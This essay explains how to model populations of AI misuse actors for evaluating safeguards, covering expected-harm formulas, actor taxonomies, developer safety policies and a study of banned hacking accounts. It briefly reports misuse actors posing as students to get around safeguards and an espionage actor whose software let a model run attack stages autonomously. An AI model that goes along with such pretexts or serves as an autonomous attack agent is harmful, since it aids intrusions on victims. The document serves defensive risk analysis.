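# Modeling the Actual Population of AI Misuse Actors Instead of One Optimal Adversary

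## The worst-case attacker and the population of attackers

AI misuse is using an AI system to cause harm, or in a way its provider forbids because it might cause harm. Misuse actors, the people and groups who attempt it, range from individuals polishing a fraudulent email to state agencies developing malware. AI companies try to stop them with safeguards, which are measures that prevent, slow or detect misuse, such as model refusals, account bans and identity checks.

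Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on whom it has to stop. Computer security traditionally assumes a worst-case adversary, an imagined attacker who knows the defense, has ample skill and time, and always picks the best available attack. The alternative is to describe the actor population, meaning all the misuse actors relevant to a given harm, by how many there are of each type. A type is a class of actors similar enough in skill, resources, persistence and goal to treat as one.

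Much work on AI safety assumes one standard attacker, rather than the strongest attacker or a population of them. This is often a novice, meaning someone without specialist training in the field of the intended harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), for example, builds its argument around a "lone wolf" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, though it allows for differences in how long such people keep trying.

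### Where the worst-case adversary comes from

The idea comes from military telegraphy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for cipher systems. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives an English translation. The second principle, which became famous, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, which the users can easily change, stays secret.

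In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system being used. Real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, but Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, since an enemy will eventually find the system out. For part of the analysis, Shannon also assumed that the enemy has unlimited time and manpower. He compared this approach to game theory, which assumes that the opponent finds out one's strategy.

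Game theory turns the assumption into a rule for choosing. Write L(d, a) for the harm that follows when the defender chooses defense d and the attacker chooses attack a. An opponent who knows d will pick whichever attack makes L largest. The defender should therefore pick the defense for which that largest value is smallest:

min over d of [ max over a of L(d, a) ]

This is the minimax rule. How often anyone will actually try attack a appears nowhere in it.

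Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, gave the adversary a definite list of powers. Their "saboteur" can obtain any message that crosses the network, start a conversation with any user, and be contacted by users. In one of their examples, Alice sends Bob a secret, encrypted so that only Bob can read it, and Bob confirms by sending it back, encrypted for Alice. The saboteur intercepts the first message and forwards it under the saboteur's own name. Bob, following the protocol, sends the secret back encrypted for the saboteur. This attack doesn't break the cipher, and a designer who considered only eavesdroppers would have missed the flaw. Dolev and Yao also proved exactly which protocols of certain kinds resist every such attack. They call their definition of security conservative, because some of the attacks it counts depend on conversations that may never happen.

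If weaker attackers can do nothing that the strongest cannot, such a proof guarantees that the defense holds against every attacker, and the defender doesn't need to know who they are or how many exist. The guarantee also holds when attackers learn. It is most attractive where a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. But it covers only attackers with the powers listed in the model. Dolev and Yao's saboteur, for example, is the worst case only under their assumptions that the encryption itself is unbreakable and that nobody can tamper with the directory of public keys.

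### What the worst case cannot tell

Suppose a company can afford only one of two safeguards, A or B, and the best attacker can get past both. A may stop 95% of the attempts that real people make, and B 40%. Worst-case analysis counts both as failures, so it gives the company no reason to choose A over B, or to buy either. It also provides no estimate of how much harm to expect next year.

A test that recognizes only complete success is of little use for choosing among partial safeguards. This matters less in cryptography, where a designer can often replace an insecure protocol with a provably secure one. Safeguards on AI systems do not come with such proofs, and nearly all of them are partial. Clymer and colleagues measure them by the time a tester needs to get around them, which treats a safeguard's strength as a matter of degree.

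Security researchers ran into the same problem with ordinary internet crime. If attackers were sure to find and exploit every user's weak point, most users would be harmed every year, and most are not. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, attributes the gap to the attacker's costs. Someone who attacks a million people at once needs the attack to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of a victim's dog will occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. This limit would disappear if each user had a dedicated attacker, but that would require billions of attackers.

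A worst-case analysis can also lead designers to defend against the wrong threat. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson surveyed failures in retail banking systems and found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, while the designers had prepared for codebreakers. The designers could have included careless management in their list of dangers, but worst-case analysis doesn't require analysts to check that list against records of actual fraud.

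Analysts also misjudge who will misuse a technology. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public source code for encryption would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing (Goldstein and Sastry, *The PPOu Framework*, 2024). One cause of such errors is "mirroring", the habit of assuming that adversaries will misuse a technology the way the analyst would.

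Machine learning may have its own example. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) report that a founding paper on the subject from 2013 had more than 7,700 citations. Yet they knew of no documented case in which a malicious actor had used the mathematically optimized version of the attack to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask. There may be undocumented cases, but the lack of documented ones is still striking after a decade of research on the threat. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more broadly that testing what a model can do identifies a hazard, and that assessing the risk also requires knowing how often people will use the capability and what damage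 they will do.

### Expected harm from a population

The population approach puts those missing quantities into a sum:

Expected harm = sum over types of (number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success)

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattack from these four factors and expresses the result as economic damage per year. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

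The number of actors is how many people or groups of a given type attempt the harm during the period, usually a year. Attempts per actor is how often each of them tries. The chance of success is the share of attempts that end in harm with existing safeguards in place. It is often lower than people expect, because most attacks have several steps and, in Murray and colleagues' model, an attacker must complete them all. Five independent steps with an 80% chance each give only a 33% chance overall. Harm per success is the average damage when an attempt works, measured in dollars, lives or another suitable unit.

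In the same terms, the worst-case calculation is:

Worst-case harm = maximum over attackers of (chance of success × harm per success)

The maximum leaves out the first two factors. Adding ten thousand novices does not change it, and neither does a safeguard that stops all of them.

In a hypothetical example, 495 opportunists each make two attempts a year. One in ten of their unblocked attempts succeeds, and each success does $10,000 of damage. One skilled group makes ten attempts, gets past either safeguard every time, succeeds in half of them, and does $1 million of damage with each success. Safeguard A blocks 950 of the 1,000 attempts and safeguard B blocks 400, all of them by opportunists.

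| Safeguard | Attempts blocked | Worst-case harm per attempt | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $500,000 | $5,990,000 |
| A | 950 | $500,000 | $5,040,000 |
| B | 400 | $500,000 | $5,590,000 |

A is worth $550,000 a year more than B, a difference that the worst-case column does not show. But A, which blocks 95% of attempts, removes only about 16% of the expected harm, because most of the harm comes from the group, which A does not affect. Without the group in the population, A would remove about 96%. A count of blocked attempts is therefore a poor measure of a safeguard by itself. The population calculation still includes the strongest attacker, because the group is one term of the sum and in this case the largest.

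The fuller answer requires estimating all four factors for every type of attacker. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the factors in one of their models, the experts' estimates varied far more for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities. Some of this difference arises because probabilities must lie between zero and one. Still, worst-case analysis doesn't require estimates of the number of actors or attempts.

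A single model can combine the two approaches. Murray and colleagues model a population of attackers by counting actors and attempts, but they assume the worst case for safeguards, in which every actor has complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. Actors get this access either by circumventing safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. This assumption suits a study of what AI could add to cybercrime, but it prevents a company from using the model to compare A with B.

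### Skill, persistence, goal and uplift

The four factors depend on the actors' attributes. Analysts disagree on how many attributes a useful description needs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses six, but skill, persistence and goal affect the formula's result most.

Skill is what an actor can do unaided. Murray and colleagues borrow a five-level scale of operational capacity for cyberattacks. It runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The scale grades operations, so they define an OC3 actor as one who can carry out operations up to OC3 but no higher. Skill raises the chance of success and determines which targets an actor can attack. Hobbyists, for example, generally cannot attack critical infrastructure.

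Persistence is how much time, and how many failed attempts, an actor accepts before giving up. Clymer and colleagues express the time as a distribution f(t), the share of actors who will invest time t, and pair it with a curve p(t), the chance of success after that much work. The overall chance of success is then the average of the curve over the distribution:

Chance of success = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

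Suppose half of a group gives up after one month, when the chance of success is 1%, and half after a year, when it is 20%. The average chance is 10.5%. A safeguard that adds two months of work leaves the first half with no chance and reduces the second half's chance comparatively little. The worst-case adversary has ample time by definition, so an analysis based on that adversary would show no benefit from the delay. Estimates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Clymer and colleagues count only efforts of more than two weeks, which excludes someone who asks a chatbot one alarming question and then stops. Counting such people would mean many more attempts and a much lower average chance of success.

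An actor's goal, which may be money, intelligence, disruption or simply injury to others, affects both whether they make an attempt and how much harm a success causes. As Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue, financially motivated actors are likely to adopt an AI tool that substantially cuts their costs, while harm is greatest when a tool appeals to someone who is both very capable and intent on doing a lot of damage.

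Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with an AI system than with the tools they already have. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate the need for this comparison with a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but it did not test whether the chatbot did better than a search engine. Later studies did make the comparison, and Goldstein and Sastry describe the resulting picture as messier.

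Uplift is the expected harm with the AI system available minus the expected harm without it. Clymer and colleagues model the AI system as changing only the time an attacker needs to succeed. Murray and colleagues let it change all four factors in the formula, and they distinguish a higher chance of success per attack ("efficacy uplift") from more attacks ("volume uplift") and from attacks on better-defended victims ("target uplift"). Their estimates, which they advise against using for decisions yet, suggest that all four factors contribute. They found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. If that holds up, a safety case that covers only novices leaves out part of the uplift.

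### An early look at real actors

OpenAI briefly attempted this kind of analysis in its 2020 paper introducing the language model GPT-3. Its researchers separated actors of low or moderate skill from "advanced persistent threats", which are highly skilled, well-funded and often state-sponsored groups with long-term agendas. They looked for different evidence on each.

OpenAI tracked less skilled actors by watching forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation, malware and computer fraud. It saw plenty of discussion of misuse after the release of GPT-2, the previous model, in the spring of 2019. Since then it had found fewer experiments and no successful deployments, and the discussion had tended to follow press coverage. State groups do not discuss their operations openly, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts about them. The analysts saw no discernible change in operations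 that might have gained from language models. They thought the models might not yet be worth a serious investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling what they wrote were immature.

OpenAI's researchers also gave an economic reason why they had seen little misuse. A disinformation bot that writes coherently 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. They concluded that low- and mid-skill actors were not an immediate threat, but that significant improvements in reliability could change this. That conclusion is now out of date, as Murray and colleagues note that by 2025 AI systems were giving attackers meaningful help in real cyberattacks.

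## Deciding what to count and sorting actors into types

The formula for expected harm starts with the number of actors, so an analyst first has to decide what counts as one actor. An AI company sees accounts, which do not correspond one-to-one with people.

### Accounts, people, groups and campaigns

Accounts are the easiest unit to count because the provider can see and ban them. Suppose one person opens ten accounts in turn, makes five attempts on each, and loses each one to a ban. Counting accounts gives ten actors with five attempts each. The total of 50 attempts is correct, so an estimate of last year's harm may still be accurate. But an estimate of the effect of bans will be wrong, because each account appears to belong to someone who gave up after a ban, even though nobody gave up.

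Resellers cause the opposite error, making many people look like one. If someone resells access to an AI system to 200 customers through one account, the provider sees a single, constantly active actor with unusually varied interests, though most of the customers may be people who would try twice and stop.

Counting people fixes both errors if the analyst can link accounts to people, but it works badly for teams. Suppose one member of a crew writes malware, another sends deceptive emails, and a third negotiates the ransom. Counting people gives three actors, none of whom could carry out the attack alone. Counting the group gives one capable actor. But groups split, share members and hire contractors, so it is often unclear where one group ends and another begins.

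A campaign is a series of related attacks over a period, usually against a particular set of targets. Investigators often recognize a campaign before they know who is behind it. Campaigns are a natural unit for adding up damage but a poor one for counting actors, because a group that runs four campaigns a year would look like four groups, each with a quarter of its persistence.

Cybersecurity analysts get around the problem by using several units at once. OASIS's *STIX™ Version 2.1*, a standard format for sharing information about cyberattacks, has separate records for campaigns, threat actors, and "intrusion sets", which are groups of activity that seem to come from one organization. In an invented intrusion set called "Bobcat Breakin", the actors release a bobcat in an office so that frightened staff leave their computers unlocked. The analysts have recorded the tactic, an alias and three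 goals, but don't yet know where the actors get the bobcats. By linking records, an analyst can attribute a campaign to an intrusion set without naming anyone.

A company could treat accounts the same way, as evidence, linking them to actors when it can. It would count whoever decides whether to continue after a failure as one actor, because persistence describes that decision. By this test, the ten successive accounts belong to one actor, the ransom crew is one actor, and the reseller and the 200 customers are 201 actors.

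### Zhang's six attributes

The next choice is how to describe each actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, by James Zhang of Tsinghua University, uses six attributes divided into 29 tiers. Zhang wrote it for developers deciding whether to release a model, especially an open-weight one.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Basic: prompts existing services; Intermediate: runs its own models; Advanced: builds software around models; Expert: alters a model's parameters; Pioneer: makes breakthroughs |
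| Prior domain knowledge (skill in the field of the harm) | Uninformed; Aware; Educated; Skilled; Authoritative |
| Organizational capacity | Siloed: 1–4 people; Group: 4–12; Specialized: 12–30; Structured: 30–100; Institutional: 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | General: public resources; Privileged: restricted resources; Dedicated: self-controlled facilities; Extensive: large-scale facilities |
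| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; to $50,000; to $1 million; to $10 million; above $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day; to a week; to a month; to six months; longer |

The scheme separates skill with AI from skill in the field relevant to the harm, which a single word like "expert" doesn't distinguish. A good microbiologist may be a beginner with AI, and the reverse is at least as common.

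Zhang took most of the tiers from earlier research on terrorism, weapons programs and hacking. For the levels of AI skill, Zhang adapted a STIX scale of hacking skill. The levels of domain knowledge are based on a five-stage model of how adults acquire skills and on studies of biological weapons programs. Those studies found that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot pass it on in writing. The organizational tiers are based mainly on a classification of 254 cases from the Global Terrorism Database. Each tier adds one feature to the tier below: a leader, then specialized roles, then central command, then an institutional memory that outlasts individual members.

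To sort actors by money, Zhang looked at what past attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the sarin program of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because there are so few cases this expensive.

The time horizon has the weakest evidence behind it. For physical attacks, Zhang used a database of American terrorism cases, but only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable dates. For cyberattacks, Zhang used "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before detection. The security firm Mandiant put the median for 2025 at 14 days. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism data cover preparation, while dwell time begins only after the break-in. Dwell time also depends on how alert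 the victim is, so a long stay doesn't necessarily mean the attacker was patient. Neither source measures how many failures an actor will accept, which is the other component of persistence.

### RAND's levels and the STIX labels

Murray and colleagues borrow the OC1 to OC5 scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on protecting AI models from theft. The scale's middle levels are professional opportunists (OC2), crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), and the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4). Each level combines skill, headcount, equipment, money and time. For example, an OC2 operation might be one person proficient in information security, with personal equipment, a few weeks and up to $10,000.

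Bundling suits a company that wants to know how strong its security must be, because the company can pick the highest level it needs to withstand. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report on protecting research ideas, again uses five levels of capacity. The scale is less suited to describing a population, because real actors are often strong in one respect and weak in another. No single RAND level fits Zhang's example of a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and time.

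Like Zhang, STIX records the attributes separately. It has twelve labels for the kind of actor, such as criminal or terrorist, and seven for the actor's role, such as malware author or sponsor. It grades skill in seven steps, from "none" to "strategic", the level of an attacker who can plant weaknesses in a supply chain. Resources have their own scale, from an individual to a government. *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, a copy of the skill scale from an earlier version of STIX, explains that skill and resources are separate because an innovative hacker may have almost no resources, while someone with minimal skill may have the resources of an organized crime ring.

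### Why the goal has to be included

Zhang's six attributes don't include an actor's goals, because Zhang set out to classify the capacities that help someone cause harm with AI. But both of the worked examples mention goals in their descriptions. One is a "radicalized graduate researcher" in microbiology who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. Without the word "radicalized", the description fits many graduate students who will never hurt anyone.

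That is fine when a company is designing a test of how much a model helps someone with those skills, but it is a serious defect in a population model, where the number of actors means those who will make an attempt, not everyone who could.

STIX includes goals, along with ten motivations such as ideology, notoriety, revenge and personal gain. OASIS connects motivation with persistence. A spy who acts out of nationalism may work quietly for years, whereas a vandal who wants attention may soon lose interest. Knowing an actor's goal therefore helps an analyst estimate persistence, which is harder to observe.

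### How AI companies describe the actors

Zhang also collected every description of a misuse actor from the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as of April 21, 2026. These policies specify which capabilities trigger stricter safeguards. The survey covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The coding company Magic gave the fullest description of an actor, someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing on an attack. Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and OpenAI indicated the education or background of at least some of their actors. OpenAI, for instance, defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind and Meta relied mainly on undefined labels such as "low to medium resourced" and "high-skilled". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described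 no actor. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing of the kind, although they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Vague labels make test results hard to interpret. Several of the policies promise realistic testing, but as Zhang points out, a test can only be realistic relative to a particular actor. If a model produces a working attack about once in 100 tries, the result is alarming if the actor will try 100 times and much less so if the actor will try only five times.

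Anthropic's wording has become more concrete since the survey. The version Zhang read referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to a "well-resourced team", such as a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs. The example specifies the team's money and knowledge, but not how much time it has.

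Two other revisions, which changed less, came out before Zhang's cutoff, but the survey used the previous versions. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still refers to "low-skilled" cyberattackers without defining them, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still does not define "low to medium resourced actors". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which Zhang did not survey, repeats the company's definition of a novice. Its middle tier for cyberattacks concerns help to "small organizations" but does not specify their size.

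Google DeepMind allows some use of a population estimate. When it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider evidence of how often people attempt the misuse in question, and it expects stronger safeguards where attempts are likely.

### Modeling the attributes together

With the attributes chosen, it is tempting to estimate each one separately: what share of actors are skilled, what share want to do great damage, and so on. This can give badly wrong answers, because the attributes may be correlated. If every actor makes the same number of attempts, then:

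Expected harm per attempt = (average chance of success × average harm per success) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive when the actors most likely to succeed would also do the most harm, and negative when they would do the least.

Suppose that half the actors succeed in 50% of their attempts and the other half in 10%. Suppose also that half would do $1 million of damage per success and the other half $10,000. Multiplying the average success rate by the average damage gives $151,500 per attempt. If the skilled actors are also the ones who want to do great damage, the true figure is $250,500. If the skilled actors have modest aims, it is $52,500. The harm differs almost fivefold between these two cases, even though the separate estimates of skill and intent are the same.

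Google DeepMind makes a judgment of this kind when it sets security levels. It reasons that the actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be as capable of stealing the model as RAND's OC3 groups. This argument depends on how potential gain and the ability to steal are combined in the same actors, which can't be worked out from separate estimates of each.

Types are a simple way to keep correlated attributes together, since each type specifies a whole combination, but the number of types has to be small. Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 combinations, and adding the ten STIX motivations would make 125,000. Even if a company had 500 well-documented cases, at least 12,000 of Zhang's combinations would have no cases. If those 500 cases were divided evenly among five types, each type would have 100. If 20 of the 100 actors in one type returned after a ban, the margin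 of error on that 20% would be about 8 percentage points either way. With ten cases in a type and the same return rate, it would be about 25 points.

A reasonable rule is to split a type only when the split would change a decision. Beginners who want money and beginners who want attention should be separate types if a safeguard deters only the first group. One type is enough if every safeguard affects both groups alike and they do similar damage. Zhang allows a profile to cover a range of tiers, such as any time horizon up to a month, so the scheme also works for broad types. Analysts who record each case's attributes separately before grouping the cases can later redraw the types without rereading the evidence.

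### Five types for AI-assisted cybercrime

The table below lists hypothetical types of cybercrime actors, including states that carry out intrusions. The entries are assumptions for illustration and follow Zhang's tiers where those fit.

| Type | Skill | Resources | Persistence | Goal | Observable marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabbler | Basic with AI; knows little about hacking | One person; under $1,000 | Hours; stops after a few refusals | Curiosity or notoriety | One short burst of requests with no specific victim |
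| Fraudster | Basic with AI; practiced at deceiving people | One to four people; under $50,000 | Months; drops a method when it stops paying | Money from individuals | Many similar messages under different invented identities |
| Tool seller | Builds software around models; skilled programmer | One to twelve people; under $50,000 | Months; comes back after bans while customers pay | Money from other criminals | Weeks of work on one product; advertisements on forums |
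| Extortion group | Builds software around models; skilled at intrusion | 12 to 100 people; $1 million to $10 million | Months; switches victims after a failure | Ransom from organizations | Named target companies; files from their networks |
| State-backed group | Can alter models; top experts in intrusion | Over 100 people; over $10 million | Years; returns to the same target after failures | Intelligence, disruption or revenue | Targets that match a government's interests; tools from earlier operations |

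Dabblers and fraudsters have about the same skill with AI, so a scale based on technical skill alone would merge them. But they differ in goal and persistence, so a refusal that ends a dabbler's attempt may only lead a fraudster to rephrase the request. The analyst should count the tool seller's customers under their own types, which for most would be fraudster or dabbler, and not in the seller's row.

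The table has no column for the number of actors. An analyst has to get that number from evidence, and can do so only if real actors can be sorted into the types.

### Signs that the types don't work

If two analysts sort the same case differently, the count for each type depends on who did the sorting. A company can check for this by having two people classify the same cases independently. Raw agreement is misleading when one type is very common, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

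κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two analysts each label 80 of 100 cases as dabblers and the rest as not dabblers. They would agree on 68 cases by chance. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is only 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Zhang's worked examples suggest that analysts could easily disagree about how to classify an actor. The radicalized researcher has little experience with AI beyond consumer products, yet Zhang codes this person as Intermediate, the tier for people who run their own models. Another analyst might well choose Basic. The second example, a criminal gang of five, rents its infrastructure, but Zhang places it in the tier for actors who own and control their facilities. Zhang checked the taxonomy against thirteen published criteria for a good classification,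 but none of them covers whether different people would classify the same case alike. Cybersecurity organizations also describe threat actors inconsistently, and OASIS's Threat Actor Context (TAC) Technical Committee exists to make their descriptions compatible.

A type also fails if an analyst can't observe anything that separates its members from other actors. A provider that bans an actor on the first day will find it hard to judge how persistent that actor is. Goals can be hidden too, since a security tester with permission to break into a network may make the same requests as a criminal. An analyst can sometimes solve this by merging the type with the most similar one. But a radicalized researcher could do far more harm than other microbiologists while making the same kinds of requests, so it is better to keep that type separate and give its number as an assumed range, based on evidence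 from outside the provider's records.

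## What banned accounts and threat reports show

Staff at AI companies are best placed to see AI misuse because they can read what users ask for. Several companies publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and disrupted. These reports are the nearest thing to a list of real misuse actors, but they are not a random sample. They cover only actors who used that company's product, attracted attention and left enough evidence to write about. If these actors differ systematically from the rest, the reports give a distorted picture, which statisticians call selection bias.

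### How 832 accounts got into a study

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations. The researchers summarized what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior. ATT&CK lists 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or stealing data, and many techniques for achieving each. The accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

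Anthropic banned more accounts than these in the same period. Guru and colleagues kept only the ones with enough detail to match to the catalog, which favors long and busy accounts. Someone who asks for a virus, gets a refusal and leaves would probably not appear in the sample.

This affects even the simplest result, that the median account used 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues remark that five years ago such breadth might have pointed to a well-resourced, mature operation. Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts that used two techniques each and 1,000 that used 16 each. If it can document 2% of the first group and half of the second, its study will contain 100 accounts from the first and 500 from the second. The median in the study will be 16 techniques, although the median across all 6,000 banned accounts is two.

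Guru and colleagues also use "account" and "actor" interchangeably. The two often differ, as Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, shows. Two linked Iranian units had 16 accounts between them, while a single account relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A hacktivist used only access keys stolen from legitimate customers for a month, so the activity appeared under the victims' names. Guru and colleagues do not estimate how many of the 832 accounts belonged to people with a legitimate purpose, such as security testers.

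### A score for concern, not success

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: how threatening the actor seems, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and how much damage the actor did or could have done. They then sorted the scores into low, medium, high and critical bands.

The formula for expected harm multiplies its factors, as traditional equations for cyber risk do, so a zero in any factor makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues wanted a score that would still flag an account when one component was missing or unclear. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a working, self-spreading exploit. In another, someone deliberately builds malware, but there is no sign of a victim yet. Multiplication would score both cases at zero, although a security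 team would want to know about them.

Adding the components makes sense for deciding which accounts to look at first, but the total can't stand in for expected harm. If each component ran from 0 to 10, accounts with components of 9, 9 and 0 and of 6, 6 and 6 would both total 18, but multiplying the components would give 0 for the first and 216 for the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that scores 60 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30, and the average score, 46.8, can't be converted into victims or dollars.

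### Preparation and live intrusion

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% developed malware with it, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers rely on AI less once they are inside a network. But Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so it may be that most of these actors never got inside a network, or that they used other tools when they did.

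The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, nearly 10 points above the overall average, and no other technique was as good a marker of a high score. Part of the gap may come from the scoring itself, if help inside a victim's network earns more points for the model's contribution. To avoid the same problem with technical skill, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before comparing the two, but they describe no similar step for lateral movement. Comparing the 54 accounts with the rest on confirmed damage would avoid the problem.

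The account holder with the highest score, 100, was an actor Anthropic calls GTG-1002, whose espionage campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. Counting techniques would not have singled out this actor, which used 30, fewer than some low-risk accounts. According to Guru and colleagues, it stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack and select the next step.

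ATT&CK has no category for that, so none of the 13,873 observations records it directly. Guru and colleagues predict that such software will increasingly separate dangerous actors from the rest, but their evidence is mainly the one case. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, independent security researchers disputed Anthropic's description of that case as an unprecedented automated attack.

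### Skill and risk among the people who were caught

Among the 832 accounts, technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28) and explained about 8% of its variation, although security analysts often treat skill as a guide to how dangerous an attacker is. The number of techniques an actor used was no better as a guide (r = 0.27). It also didn't matter whether the actor used the chat interface, the programming interface or an agentic coding tool.

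If this were true of all misuse actors, there would be little point in sorting them by skill. Anthropic's September report draws a similar conclusion from its cases, that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. But skill may matter more among all actors than among those a company catches. Skilled actors are presumably better at hiding, and this alone can weaken the correlation, as in this hypothetical population of 1,000:

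| Type of actor | Number | Chance of detection | Number detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, dangerous requests | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Skilled, mild requests | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Unskilled, dangerous requests | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Unskilled, mild requests | 600 | 30% | 180 |

The correlation between skill and dangerous requests is 0.52 across all 1,000 actors, but 0.29 among the 320 whom the company detects. Only 14% of unskilled actors make dangerous requests, but 31% of detected unskilled actors do, because making such requests makes an unskilled actor more likely to be detected.

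Errors in judging users' skill would weaken the correlation further. Analysts have to infer skill from conversations in which an AI does much of the technical work, and users may lie about themselves. Google reported in November 2025 that some misuse actors posed as students to get around safeguards.

The figure of 0.28 supports a narrower conclusion, that ranking detected accounts by skill alone would do little to help a company decide which to investigate first.

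### Testing the rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They conclude that the population of misuse actors is growing and moving toward riskier activities, and that this doesn't require the actors to become more skilled. Researchers who study criminal forums, where they can observe people no AI company has caught, have reached a different conclusion.

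The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If about 416 accounts came from each half of the year, the margin of error on the 22.6-point difference would be about 7 points.

Better detection is a more serious alternative. Guru and colleagues concede that it may have contributed, but they don't estimate by how much. The following calculation is original and does not come from their study. It uses odds, here the number of accounts rated medium or higher for every account rated low. The odds were 0.335 / 0.665 = 0.50 in the first half and 0.561 / 0.439 = 1.28 in the second. They depend on both the population and the company's ability to find each kind of actor:

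Observed odds = odds in the population × (detection rate for higher-risk actors / detection rate for low-risk actors)

"Detection" here covers every step between misusing Claude and appearing in the dataset, including whether investigators had enough detail. The observed odds rose about 2.5-fold. The same rise would appear with no change in the population if detection of higher-risk actors improved 2.5-fold relative to detection of low-risk ones.

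Suppose there are 1,000 higher-risk and 2,000 low-risk actors in both halves of the year. In the first half, the company detects 10% of each group, so 100 of the 300 actors it detects, or 33%, are higher-risk. In the second half, it detects 25% of the higher-risk actors and still 10% of the low-risk actors, so 250 of the 450 it detects, or 56%, are higher-risk.

A smaller improvement would explain part of the rise. The table assumes that in the first half Anthropic detected both groups equally well.

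| Change in detection of higher-risk actors relative to low-risk ones | Implied share of higher-risk actors in the second half |
|---|---|
| 0.75 times as good | 63% |
| No change | 56% |
| 1.5 times as good | 46% |
| 2 times as good | 39% |
| 2.5 times as good | 34% |
| 3 times as good | 30% |

The top row covers the possibility that dangerous actors became harder to catch, which would make the real rise larger than the observed one.

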